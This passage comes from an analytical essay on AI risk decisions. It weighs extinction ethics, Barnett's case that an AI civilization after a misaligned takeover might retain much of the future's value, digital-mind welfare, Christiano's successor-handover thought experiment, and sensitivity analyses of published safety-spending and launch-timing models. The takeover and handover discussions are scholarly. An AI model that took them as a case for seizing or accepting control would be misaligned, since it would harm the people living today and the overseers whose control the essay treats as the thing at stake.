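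Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the guide should turn back simply to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent, which doesn't require adopting anyone else's attitude to risk. Deferring to future people is also difficult because our choices affect who they will be. A couple might choose between having a cautious child with an uncertain life now and a different, adventurous child with a safe life later. Whichever child they had would have preferred the kind of prospects the other would have faced.

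Their practical objection applies even to someone who accepts strong risk aversion. Preventing dictatorship, war and factory farming would directly reduce the chance of a miserable future. For any given reduction in that chance, it is always better to make a tolerable future more likely than to make extinction more likely. Realistic ways of hastening extinction would involve war, engineered diseases or reckless AI development, which could easily leave survivors in a worse world and so might make a miserable future more likely.

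### Improving the future instead of securing it

Even if the sign is positive, survival may not be the best thing to work on. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates the chance that humanity survives this century from how good the future will be if it does. He suggests that the chance of survival is above 80 percent, but that a surviving future will probably be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, multiply the two numbers to approximate the expected value of the future:

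value = surviving × flourishing = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, suppose the future would be worth 0.10 on average if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10. Reaching the best feasible future if humanity survives, with the same risk of extinction, would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. Increasing the average value of a future in which humanity survives from 0.10 to 0.125 would do as much good as making survival certain.

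The low figure for flourishing comes from the idea that only a narrow range of possible futures would be nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a world of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe. Today's rich countries are an example if factory farming is as bad as its critics think.

Cost-effectiveness also depends on how much improvement the money buys. In this example, adding one percentage point to flourishing is worth eight times as much as adding one to survival, so spending on survival is better if it adds more than eight times as many points. MacAskill thinks that flourishing is probably less tractable, and he claims only that it deserves roughly comparable priority. Researchers can name particular threats to survival, such as engineered pathogens, but it is harder to say what would make civilization better a million years from now.

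The worked example gives a similar result for AI. If the future is good and worth 10 times A1, halving a 10 percent risk of AI catastrophe does as much good as making the future after successful AI 6 percent better. A rushed launch that avoided catastrophe but left a small group permanently in charge could therefore do more harm than the risk it avoided.

The cutoff also depends on how AI affects the quality of the future. If the future without AI is worth 10 times A1 and successful AI doubles that value, the cutoff rises from 4 percent to 50 percent. If AI makes the future a tenth worse, no risk is acceptable. Most published calculations focus on whether AI will kill everyone and include little about whether it is more likely to improve the future or make it worse.

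### Leaving the decision to later generations

People who are unsure whether the long-term future will be good or bad often appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Later generations will know more and can decide not to settle other planets, whereas extinction is irreversible. In the worked example with a 40 percent chance of a good future, if later generations could recognize a third of the bad futures and end them before they did much harm, the future's expected value would rise to zero and the cutoff would return to 44 percent. If they could do this for half of the bad futures, the cutoff would be 22 percent.

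The option value argument is weakest for the worst futures, because they are the least likely to have wise people in charge. A dictator who runs a world full of misery won't shut it down for moral reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore estimate a modest option value of 0.07, in a model where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Anthis calls the argument circular, because it assumes that humanity will use its options well, which is what pessimists doubt. A civilization may also be impossible to recall once its probes have left for other stars. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that some resources should go towards preventing the worst outcomes, and says explicitly that they should not go towards raising extinction risk.

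Risk aversion can make waiting look even worse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets with a 70 percent chance of both becoming utopias and a 30 percent chance of both becoming dystopias. Each planet is worth 100 as a utopia and −100 as a dystopia. A cautious person who squares the probabilities would rather have both planets empty. Humanity can die out now, or die out later with an even chance that a new technology will first let it prevent civilization on the other planet. Waiting seems obviously better for someone with these preferences, yet it scores −15.5, against −2 for dying out now. Waiting cuts the chance of the best outcome from 70 to 35 percent, and squaring exaggerates that loss. This is a reason to doubt either the decision rule or the advice it gives about extinction.

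### Not knowing the sign at all

Another response is that we are clueless about effects over millions of years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that they are extrapolating from 200 years of industrial history to perhaps 500 million more years on Earth. Someone who tried the same exercise in the distant past might not have thought of animal welfare or known there were other planets to settle.

The result depends on what cluelessness means. If it means even odds, F is zero and the decision depends on people alive today, with a cutoff of 44 percent. But someone who is truly clueless has no more reason to choose 50 percent than 45 or 55. If any probability from 40 to 60 percent is reasonable, the calculation gives a cutoff of 15 percent at one end and no meaningful cutoff at the other. Such a person could still set the distant future aside and act on effects they can foresee, but the formula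 can't justify that decision, because it is about how to act without an estimate.

### Why pessimists seldom favour extinction

Pessimists also have to consider what would replace humanity. Another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might settle the regions humans would have settled. If there is a 25 percent chance of a replacement, and its future would be more than four times as bad as ours, then human extinction makes things worse even if our own future would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most replacements to be worse by our standards, because they would share fewer of our values. Both numbers are largely guesswork, and a replacement that arrived millions of years later would have less time and space in which to do harm.

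Work to prevent extinction, such as preparing for pandemics and nuclear war, also prevents smaller disasters, after which desperate survivors might adopt crueller values or race to build dangerous technology. It often encourages international cooperation too, which makes several of the worst futures less likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that these benefits make efforts to prevent extinction roughly neutral, rather than clearly harmful, even under a very pessimistic moral view.

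People who give priority to suffering have further reasons not to promote extinction. Nearly everyone else wants humanity to survive, and violence would be wrong on most moral views, including some that a pessimist should accept might be correct. Violence would also discredit efforts to reduce suffering. Pessimists can instead work with optimists on shared aims, such as preventing wars and the mistreatment of digital minds.

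An AI catastrophe is less likely than other extinction events to leave the universe empty, because a misaligned AI could settle space itself and create vast numbers of digital minds to do its work, with no concern for their welfare.

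## Counting the welfare of AI systems after a takeover

A misaligned takeover, unlike an asteroid strike, could leave a civilization of AI systems in humanity's place. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but not necessarily for the long-term future. How bad it would be for the future depends on the retained value, k, which has been zero in the worked example so far.

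### How retained value changes the risk cutoff

When the future is worth the same amount F with or without successful AI, the cutoff is

x* = (A1 − A0) / (A1 + (1 − k)F).

A catastrophe deprives living people of A1 and destroys the part of the future that the AI systems would not replace, (1 − k)F. The table still uses the 3 percent discount rate, with A0 at 18.2 years and A1 at 32.6 years.

| Retained value (k) | What the takeover leaves | Cutoff, F = 10 × A1 | Cutoff, F = 1,000 × A1 |
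|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A future as bad as the lost one was good | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| 0 | Nothing of value | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | Half the value | 7.4% | 0.09% |
| 0.9 | Nine-tenths of the value | 22% | 0.4% |
| 1 | All of the value | 44% | 44% |

At k = 1, going ahead is better when (1 − x)(A1 + F) + xF > A0 + F. The future is worth F whatever happens, so F cancels out and leaves (1 − x)A1 > A0. The same condition applies to someone who counts only people alive today. Someone who accepts k = 1 may still care enormously about the future, but thinks it is equally valuable whoever controls it.

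Retained value, k, can also exceed 1 if AI systems would make better use of the future than people would. In the smaller future, when k is above 1.06, going ahead is better even if a takeover is certain. In the larger one, the threshold is 1.0006, and a 10 percent risk is unacceptable if k is below 0.997. The interests of living people therefore determine whether to go ahead only if k is almost exactly 1.

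The k in the formula is an average over every kind of AI catastrophe, and some would leave no AI civilization behind. For example, someone might use AI to design a virus that killed everyone before any AI system could maintain its own power stations. If half of all catastrophes were like this and k was 0.8 in the rest, the average would be 0.4.

### Barnett's argument about delay

Supporters of delay often rely on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that even a small cut in existential risk is worth a long wait. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, objects that this argument treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike, even though AIs could form a civilization afterward. Utilitarians care about welfare or satisfied preferences, whoever has them, so to favor a human civilization they need a reason to expect less of these in an AI one. Barnett finds only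 weak reasons.

He suspects that many supporters of delay value the human species for its own sake. He rejects this preference as speciesist and points out that it could justify withholding a cure for ageing for a century to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Without that preference, he argues, aligning AI with human wishes is roughly neutral for the long-term future. Aligning AI is still clearly good for people alive today, but they would lose a great deal from a long pause.

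The next table shows how much a delay would have to reduce an initial 10 percent risk to be worthwhile. In this worked example, F is 10 times A1, and later generations lose nothing from the delay itself.

| Retained value (k) | Reduction needed, one-year delay | Reduction needed, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.31 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.9 | 0.94 points | 9.2 points |
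| 1 | 1.9 points | Not worthwhile even if it removes all the risk |

In the 2026 essay, Barnett says that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. In this example, both judgements hold for any k between 0 and 1. But if the future is worth 1,000 times A1, the second judgement holds only if k is above about 0.986.

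In a large future, a utilitarian can therefore favor delay just because AI systems would probably do a few percent worse than humans, without any special attachment to humans. Barnett is right that people should argue that AI systems would do worse instead of assuming it. But uncertainty about whether they would do better or worse doesn't make a takeover neutral, because the average k could be 0.7 or 1.3, and either would matter far more than what happens to people alive today.

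Barnett also argues that a delay might only postpone an inevitable transition to an AI-controlled world, in which case the delay's effects would fade over time. This objection concerns how much a delay lowers the risk, not the value of an AI civilization. If extra safety research turned a failed launch into a successful one, the benefit could last as long as people kept control.

### Whether the AI systems would be conscious

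Bostrom described a technologically advanced future with nobody there to enjoy it as "a Disneyland without children". If AI systems had no experiences, k would be zero on any view that counts only conscious welfare.

Barnett doubts that consciousness is so rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so it may have evolved more than once. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could imitate that processing. According to one of them, global workspace theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems at once.

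But sceptics don't have to believe that biology is special. In the comments on Barnett's essay, one reader explains that many people who expect disaster think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. On this picture, joy, curiosity and friendship are things humans happen to steer towards, and a machine could be very good at steering without any of them. The fact that consciousness evolved repeatedly in animals would then say little about machines. (The reader expects this picture to be wrong.)

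Commercial pressures could make AI systems either more or less likely to be conscious. *Digital Minds* suggests that the designs that produce consciousness may have little or no commercial value, but notes that some influential AI researchers are trying to make systems more capable by giving them features such as a global workspace.

The answer also depends on what welfare is. If it consists of getting what one wants, even unconscious systems might have some. That view makes high welfare suspiciously easy to achieve. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a digital mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Anyone who doubts that satisfying this preference adds value should also hesitate to give an AI civilization a high k just because it gets what it wants.

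### What the AI systems would create

Even conscious AI systems might do little of value with the future. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote an influential 2018 post on the subject that separates two questions people tend to confuse, according to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary written partly with a language model. One is whether an AI system can suffer or be harmed, which would give people duties towards it. The other is whether we should be happy to see it fulfil its preferences. People could owe an AI system kind treatment and still have good reason not to let it control the future.

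Christiano thinks people who feel happy for their "AI descendants" are picturing them as children, when they could just as well picture them as companies. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its equivalent of profit.

Barnett replies that an automated PepsiCo could be full of satisfied minds. He points out that people enjoy getting luxury watches, though these are not obviously a worthier goal than paperclips. He also expects AI systems to pick up many human ideas about what matters, because they learn from human writing. And he argues that AI systems would not have to do much to match humans by utilitarian standards, since few humans are utilitarians, most would rather conserve nature than fill it with happy minds, and he expects them to spend most of their wealth on themselves.

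Much of the disagreement is about whether most of the future's value would be created deliberately or as a by-product of other activities. Another commenter on Barnett's essay, who works on preventing AI takeovers, argues that minds designed to have wonderful lives could contain far more value per unit of computing power than minds that are just doing a job. If so, even a small altruistic minority could create most of the future's value, and the comparison between humans and AI systems would depend on which group is more likely to include such a minority.

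Rohin Shah, also in the comments, offers a toy model in which a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's broad moral ideas and people hold 1,000 of them, including yours. If people keep control and each set they hold gets equal weight, yours gets 1/1,000 of the influence. An AI system that picked its values at random from the million would give yours an expected weight of 1/1,000,000. By your standards, k is then 0.001 for deliberately created value.

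Suppose a takeover preserves all the by-product value. When F is 10 times A1 and by-products make up 90 percent of the value of a human-led future, k is about 0.9 and the cutoff is 22 percent. If by-products make up only 1 percent, k is about 0.01 and the cutoff is 4.1 percent. Shah's model probably exaggerates the difference in deliberate value, since AI systems trained on human writing would not have random values. They might still create much less deliberate value than people would.

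Barnett answers that the next generation of humans will also have values we cannot choose, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Shah accepts that this is a worry, but expects to have more in common with future people than with misaligned AI because they share more of his background. That seems right for the next few generations, but less clear for people a million years from now, who make F large.

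### Choosing a successor

Christiano thinks some misaligned AI could be a good successor. In his thought experiment, people simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. They then test whether its members are "nice", including whether those members would give the same chance to a civilization they had simulated themselves. If the members pass, people hand them control of the real world. Their values would not match ours, but they would have emerged from a similar history and shown some willingness to cooperate.

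Deliberately handing over to a successor AI is meant as a plan B. Suppose F is 10 times A1 and an attempt to build aligned AI has a 30 percent chance of ending in a takeover with k = 0. The attempt is then worth 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 times A1. Handing over to a successor with k = 0.8 is worth 8 times A1, even if living people get nothing. The break-even k is 0.77, and it would rise to 0.99 if the chance of failure were only 10 percent. On the total view, a deliberate handover therefore makes sense only if aligned AI looks very hard to build or the successor is about as good as we are.

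Christiano would prefer aligned AI even if people knew how to build an AI successor that would probably be good, because they could still hand over control later, after more thought. Barnett objects that this argument arbitrarily favours human values. But someone who thinks human and AI civilizations are about equally likely to choose well still has a reason to avoid a handover, because it is much harder to reverse than waiting.

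### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare. Respondents gave a median 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will ever create them. The median chance of their creation was 20 percent by 2030 and 65 percent by 2100. Respondents gave a median 10 percent chance that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience.

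Respondents were less sure whether digital minds would have good lives. They rated the expected overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one is created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median rating was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and 20 percent of respondents expected negative overall welfare. For this question, they assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

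These answers can't be used directly as estimates of k, because the question was not conditional on a takeover. Some of the respondents' reasons for optimism, such as customers' preference for cheerful assistants, would no longer apply after a takeover, but others might, such as the ability of digital minds to modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. A takeover might also free digital minds from abusive users but leave them with designers who care only about output.

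Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. They point to a larger survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. The median member of the US public gave the same estimate.

### Two illustrative estimates of k

A rough estimate of k is the product of the chance that the AI systems are conscious, the chance that their overall welfare is positive if they are, and the share of a human-led future's value that they would then reach. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

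| Case | Conscious | Welfare positive | Share of value reached | k | Cutoff, F = 10 × A1 | Cutoff, F = 1,000 × A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 90% | 80% | 0.65 | 9.8% | 0.13% |
| Pessimistic | 30% | 50% | 1% | 0.0015 | 4.0% | 0.04% |

Even the optimistic case is far from the 44 percent cutoff at k = 1, because multiplying several fairly high numbers gives a much lower one. With the same first two numbers, k would reach 1 only if an AI civilization created about 1.2 times the value of a human-led one. Barnett considers something like this possible, since AI systems might be more utilitarian than people.

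In the product, a miserable AI civilization counts as zero. If half of the conscious AI civilizations in the pessimistic case were as bad as a human-led future would be good, k would be −0.15 and the smaller future's cutoff would be 3.5 percent. The cutoff barely changes because a catastrophe already eliminates all of the future's value at k = 0. Much more intense suffering would lower the cutoff further, to 0.4 percent at k = −10. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds might experience misery, as well as bliss, beyond anything humans can feel.

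Multiplying the three numbers can also be misleading if most of a human-led future's value would come from digital minds too. Suppose there is an even chance that computers can be conscious. If they can, a human-led future is worth 1,000 times A1 and a takeover preserves half of that value. If they can't, a human-led future is worth 10 times A1 and a takeover preserves none of it. The average of the two k's is 0.25. But the expected value is 505 times A1 for the human-led future and 250 times A1 after a takeover, so the correct k is 250/505, or about 0.50.

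General doubts about machine consciousness lower k much less than they seem to, because if those doubts are justified, we also have much less to lose from a takeover. A better reason for a low k would be that a misaligned AI is less likely than people to create conscious minds when it can.

### Digital minds in a good future

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources, for several reasons. Digital minds would need no food, housing or medicine, and people could copy them almost instantly. Their designers could also remove boredom and give them more intense pleasures. Evolution favored intense pleasure less than intense pain in animals, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments but gains far less from any single meal. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster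 than people, but running them faster takes more hardware, so this wouldn't necessarily increase the total amount of experience.

In one hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If a tenth of the resources in a future worth 10 times A1 went to such minds, and their lives were as good as human ones, the future's value would rise to 129 times A1.

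This can also lower k. Suppose a takeover would leave a civilization worth 5 times A1, which is half the value of the original future but only 4 percent of the value of the future with digital minds. If humanity would eventually create these minds safely even without the AI now under consideration, F0 and F1 both rise to 129 times A1, and the cutoff falls from 7.4 to 0.35 percent.

If that AI is the only way to create them, F0 stays at 10 times A1 and the result reverses. Going ahead is better at any takeover risk below 92 percent, even if a takeover would leave nothing of value. On the total view, building AI is then much better than never building it, but waiting is still better if a later launch would be safer. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 42 discounted years of life per living person when k is zero, compared with 3.6 years in the future without digital minds.

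Someone who gives no weight to creating new people can ignore all of this, except for the welfare of any AI systems that are already conscious when the decision is made. Those systems exist whatever is decided, so their remaining lives belong in A0 and A1 alongside everyone else's.

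## How analysts report and stress-test their assumptions

The worked example has given risk cutoffs from 0.02 percent to 99.6 percent, depending on its inputs. Results in published studies vary just as widely, so readers need to know which inputs an analyst varied or held fixed, and what the analyst left out. The simplest checks are to change one input at a time, as Jones does with his safety budgets, or to solve for a break-even value. Both are easy to follow, but they can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

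### Why varying one input at a time misleads

The number of future people and the retained value, k, are two such inputs. The table shows the worked example's risk cutoffs at a 3 percent discount rate.

| Value of future people (F) | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 44% |
| 10 × A1 | 4.0% | 44% |
| 1,000 × A1 | 0.04% | 44% |

F has a large effect on the cutoff when k is 0 and none when k is 1. Suppose an analyst's main case sets F to 0 and k to 1. Raising F alone leaves the cutoff at 44 percent, and so does lowering k alone. A table that changes one input at a time would show no effect for either, although changing both together can divide the cutoff by 1,000.

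Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies everything at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, calculates the result Y for many combinations, and works out how much each input contributes to the variance of Y. Two shares describe an input X:

first-order share = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total share = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

In variance-based sensitivity analysis, the first-order index for an assumption X is the share of the variance in the estimate that would disappear, on average, if someone learned X and nothing else. The total-order index is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned everything except X. A large gap between the two means that X matters mainly through its interactions with other assumptions.

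Suppose F is equally likely to be zero or 10 times A1, and k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of F. The cutoff is 44 percent in three of the four combinations and 4 percent in the fourth. Each input then has a first-order share of one-third, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third, so each input has a total share of two-thirds.

The method requires a probability distribution for every input. An analyst can estimate how many people will live, but "a 50 percent chance that they count" expresses the analyst's own moral uncertainty, which other people may not share. The choice of result also affects how much weight each change gets. When the analyst uses the variance of the cutoff, a fall from 44 to 4 percent counts almost as much as a fall from 44 to 0.04 percent. Using the logarithm of the cutoff would give the second fall much more weight.

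### Ten million draws

Jones's simulation of safety budgets is the most thorough published attempt to vary several inputs together. It draws each of five inputs from a range in which every value is equally likely.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
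| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

He calculates the best budget for each of 10 million draws, then repeats the calculation with one future generation and with a starting risk of up to 10 percent.

| Version | Mean best budget | Draws where the best budget is zero | Draws where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
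| Main case | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Starting risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases, and the abstract of the published chapter repeats this. At the end of his August 2025 slides, he describes a smaller amount, a third of 1 percent of GDP or about $100 billion a year, as straightforward to justify.

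The mean of 8.1 percent is about half the 15.8 percent that Jones gets from the central values. The benefit of spending is a product of several inputs, so a very low value for any one of them can make spending pointless, however high the others are. This happens in a third of the draws.

The ranges largely determine how often that happens. With the other inputs at their central values, spending is worthwhile if the starting risk is above 0.24 percent. A uniform range from 0 to 2 percent puts only 12 percent of the draws below that level. Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might consider a risk between 0.02 and 0.2 percent as likely as one between 0.2 and 2 percent. Then 54 percent of the draws would fall below the break-even risk, even though both ranges stop at 2 percent. That limit excludes the median answers of 5 and 10 percent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

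The ranges also affect which inputs appear important. Whether the first dollar of spending is worthwhile depends on the product of all five inputs. The effectiveness of spending accounts for more than 40 percent of the variance in the logarithm of this product, and the starting risk and the removable share account for about a quarter each. The value of life and the number of years together account for less than 5 percent. The value of life contributes little because Jones lets it vary only threefold, while the ranges for the first three inputs all begin at zero.

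### An average of budgets is not a budget

A government has to pick one budget before anyone knows how large the danger is or how well the money will work. With Jones's equation and ranges, the single budget with the highest expected utility is about 10.5 percent of GDP, which is higher than the mean of the best budgets for each draw. Spending too little does the most harm in the draws where the danger is large and money is effective, so those draws count for more in the choice.

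This also makes the 33 percent figure, the share of draws in which the best budget is zero, less informative than it looks. A budget's expected benefit depends on the average starting risk, so if that risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent, the best single budget is the same as for a known risk of 1 percent.

However, Jones's equation appears to count one year of spending as a cost and many years of spending as a benefit, as described earlier. If every year's spending counts as a cost, the best budget is zero in roughly 85 percent of the main draws, and the best single budget for all of them is also zero. With starting risks of up to 10 percent, the best budget is zero in about half the draws, and the best single budget is 5 or 6 percent of GDP. Running ten million draws tests how the result depends on the numbers in the equation, but it can't reveal a mistake in the equation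 itself, because every draw uses the same equation.

### What the simulation holds fixed

Three other choices stay fixed within each version: gamma is 2, later welfare loses 1 percent of its value a year, and catastrophe means that everyone dies. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions several of Jones's choices while praising him for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data. (The date on the slides must be a slip, since Jones wrote the paper in 2025.)

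One of Lashkari's points concerns gamma. As people get richer, they will pay more for safety, and in Jones's framework the percentage increase for each 1 percent of extra consumption is

γ + 1/v,

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, about 6. Lashkari cites studies that put this increase at between 0.5 and 1 percent. Gamma would then be only about 0.3 to 0.8, whereas Jones concentrates on values from 1 to 3.

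Such a low gamma would greatly change the results of *The A.I. Dilemma*. With growth of 10 percent a year forever and a discount rate of 2 percent, the value of future consumption is infinite at any gamma of 0.8 or below, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. In the safety-budget model, lowering gamma from 2 to 0.5 only raises the best budget at a 1 percent risk from 15.8 to about 19 percent of GDP. The same input can therefore matter far more for one question than for another, even within the same author's work. The studies also share the limitation noted earlier, because they cover only existing incomes.

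Lashkari also asks about catastrophes that do not kill people, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. Including them would require assigning life afterwards a value between those of ordinary life and death. He doubts that society can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If safety measures slow AI down, their cost includes the delay in AI's benefits, which Jones's budgets leave out.

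Expert forecasts may also be biased. Lashkari lists several possible causes, including overconfidence, the wording of questions and probability compression, the tendency to give answers too close to the middle of the scale. Compression would inflate estimates of very small risks. A simulation that takes its range from surveys would have the same bias, and more draws would not remove it.

### Inputs that move together

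Jones specifies no correlations between his inputs, and drawing them independently closely reproduces his share of zeros. But some inputs are probably correlated. An AI powerful enough to cure ageing may also be powerful enough to escape control, while a weaker one might do little good or harm.

In the worked example with no weight on future people, going ahead is worth E[(1 − x)A1]. If the risk x and the benefit A1 are correlated, this equals

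E[1 − x] × E[A1] − Cov(x, A1),

where the last term is the covariance, which is positive if larger benefits come with larger risks. Suppose that AI is equally likely to turn out weak or powerful, and that living without it is worth 1.

| | A1 | Risk of catastrophe | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 1.1 | 1% | 1.09 |
| Powerful AI | 1.8 | 60% | 0.72 |
| Average of the two | | | 0.90 |
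| Calculated from the average A1 and average risk | 1.45 | 30.5% | 1.01 |

An analyst who treats the two inputs as independent would calculate an expected value of 1.01 and recommend going ahead, because it is above 1. The correct value is 0.90, so the analyst should recommend against it. If people could find out which kind of AI they had before launching it, they would launch only the weak one, and the expected value would rise to about 1.04. Similarly, Lashkari notes that information about the danger arrives while society is deciding how far to adopt AI, which a one-time choice cannot represent.

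Gan also has to account for a correlation between the productivity of safety research and the risk without regulation. If safety research is less productive than expected, a developer also learns less during ordinary full-speed development, so the risk without regulation should be above 75 percent. Gan includes this effect when calculating what a regulator can promise. When comparing policies, Gan instead rescales the danger to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent whatever the productivity. Both approaches are reasonable, but a reader who combined their results would be mixing different assumptions about full-speed risk.

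### What a grid shows and hides

Bostrom chooses his inputs instead of drawing them at random. His main tables combine seven starting risks, from 1 to 99 percent, with seven rates of safety progress, from zero to 99 percent a year, and give the best launch date for each of the 49 combinations. Readers can find the cell closest to their own estimates without accepting anyone else's probabilities. They can also check the tables against his formula. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years but the formula gives 31.4, so the cell is probably a misprint.

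The next table counts the cells in which immediate launch is best. The first four rows come from Bostrom's grids, and the remaining rows add future people to the first of those grids. These added rows assume that the future is equally valuable with or without AI, that no other dangers threaten it, and that later generations lose nothing from delay.

| Version of the grid | Cells where immediate launch is best |
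|---|---|
| Expected years of life, no discounting | 19 of 49 |
| With a 3% discount rate | 13 |
| With discounting, and life after AI twice as good | 18 |
| With discounting, better life and curvature over years of life | 12 |
| First version, plus future people worth 10 × A1, k = 0 | 7 |
| First version, plus future people worth 1,000 × A1, k = 0 | 0 |
| First version, plus future people of any value, k = 1 | 19 |

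Bostrom concludes that his robustness checks shift the results in predictable directions without overturning them. That is fair for the inputs he varies, but the last three rows show that two inputs he leaves out can remove every recommendation to launch immediately or restore all of them.

He acknowledges both omissions. He limits the paper to people who exist now, and he puts digital minds with moral status among the "arcane" considerations, which he calls relevant and important but harder to analyse. But a finished grid doesn't show these restrictions, so readers may forget them. The number of cells also doesn't show how likely they are. A row for 99 percent safety progress a year takes up as much space as a row for 10 percent, and adding rows for slow progress would make immediate launch look more widely justified.

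### A promise that holds above a stated bound

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan requires the regulator's two promises to hold at every safety productivity above a stated bound, rather than averaging over this unknown input or tabulating results for a range of values. The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard at or below 0.0492, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe, and to limit any delay to 12 months.

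The first step is to find productivities at which no policy could keep both promises:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. At Gan's central productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
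4. Development may last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12-month delay.
5. Both promises are therefore impossible if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57 percent of the central value.

The second step is to find a policy that works. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only 12.5 percent of it for capability research instead of 50 percent, and can use the rest for safety. With this policy, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the central value. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 57 and 69 percent.

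Gan keeps the remaining risk separate from the cost to customers, which is discounted at 3 percent a year.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Five-year service value lost | Catastrophe risk at that productivity | Risk at central productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give customers a larger share | 100% | 4.1% | 8% | 8% |

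If productivity is at its central value, customers lose another 9 percent of five-year services under the first policy, and the risk falls by another 6 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of life, the welfare of future people and what would survive a takeover. Gan calculates the table without assumptions about any of these, so people with different moral views can all use it.

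Even in this kind of report, analysts' choices affect the impression readers get. The loss to customers is 13 percent over five years but 100 percent over the first two, because the policy gives them no computing power until month 30. The ceiling on the hazard is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would bring a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so the 8 percent figure depends on Gan's whole scenario rather than on the ceiling alone. Someone also has to justify the bound on productivity.

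### Planning for the worst case

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that performs as well as possible in the worst case. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. Both scaling up and waiting can reveal which it is, but the firm can't reverse any scaling it has already done. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may be too eager to scale up because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm than society does.

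They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose with its own information, then updates the cap as it learns more. A firm might still stay below the cap if it expects to learn something important by waiting. Because the firm is at least as eager as society, any good reason for it to wait is also a good reason for society to wait. The regulator therefore does at least as well with a cap as it would by setting the level directly. When there are finitely many possible technology levels, the adaptive limit is also the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), finds that some rules without the best guarantee can perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

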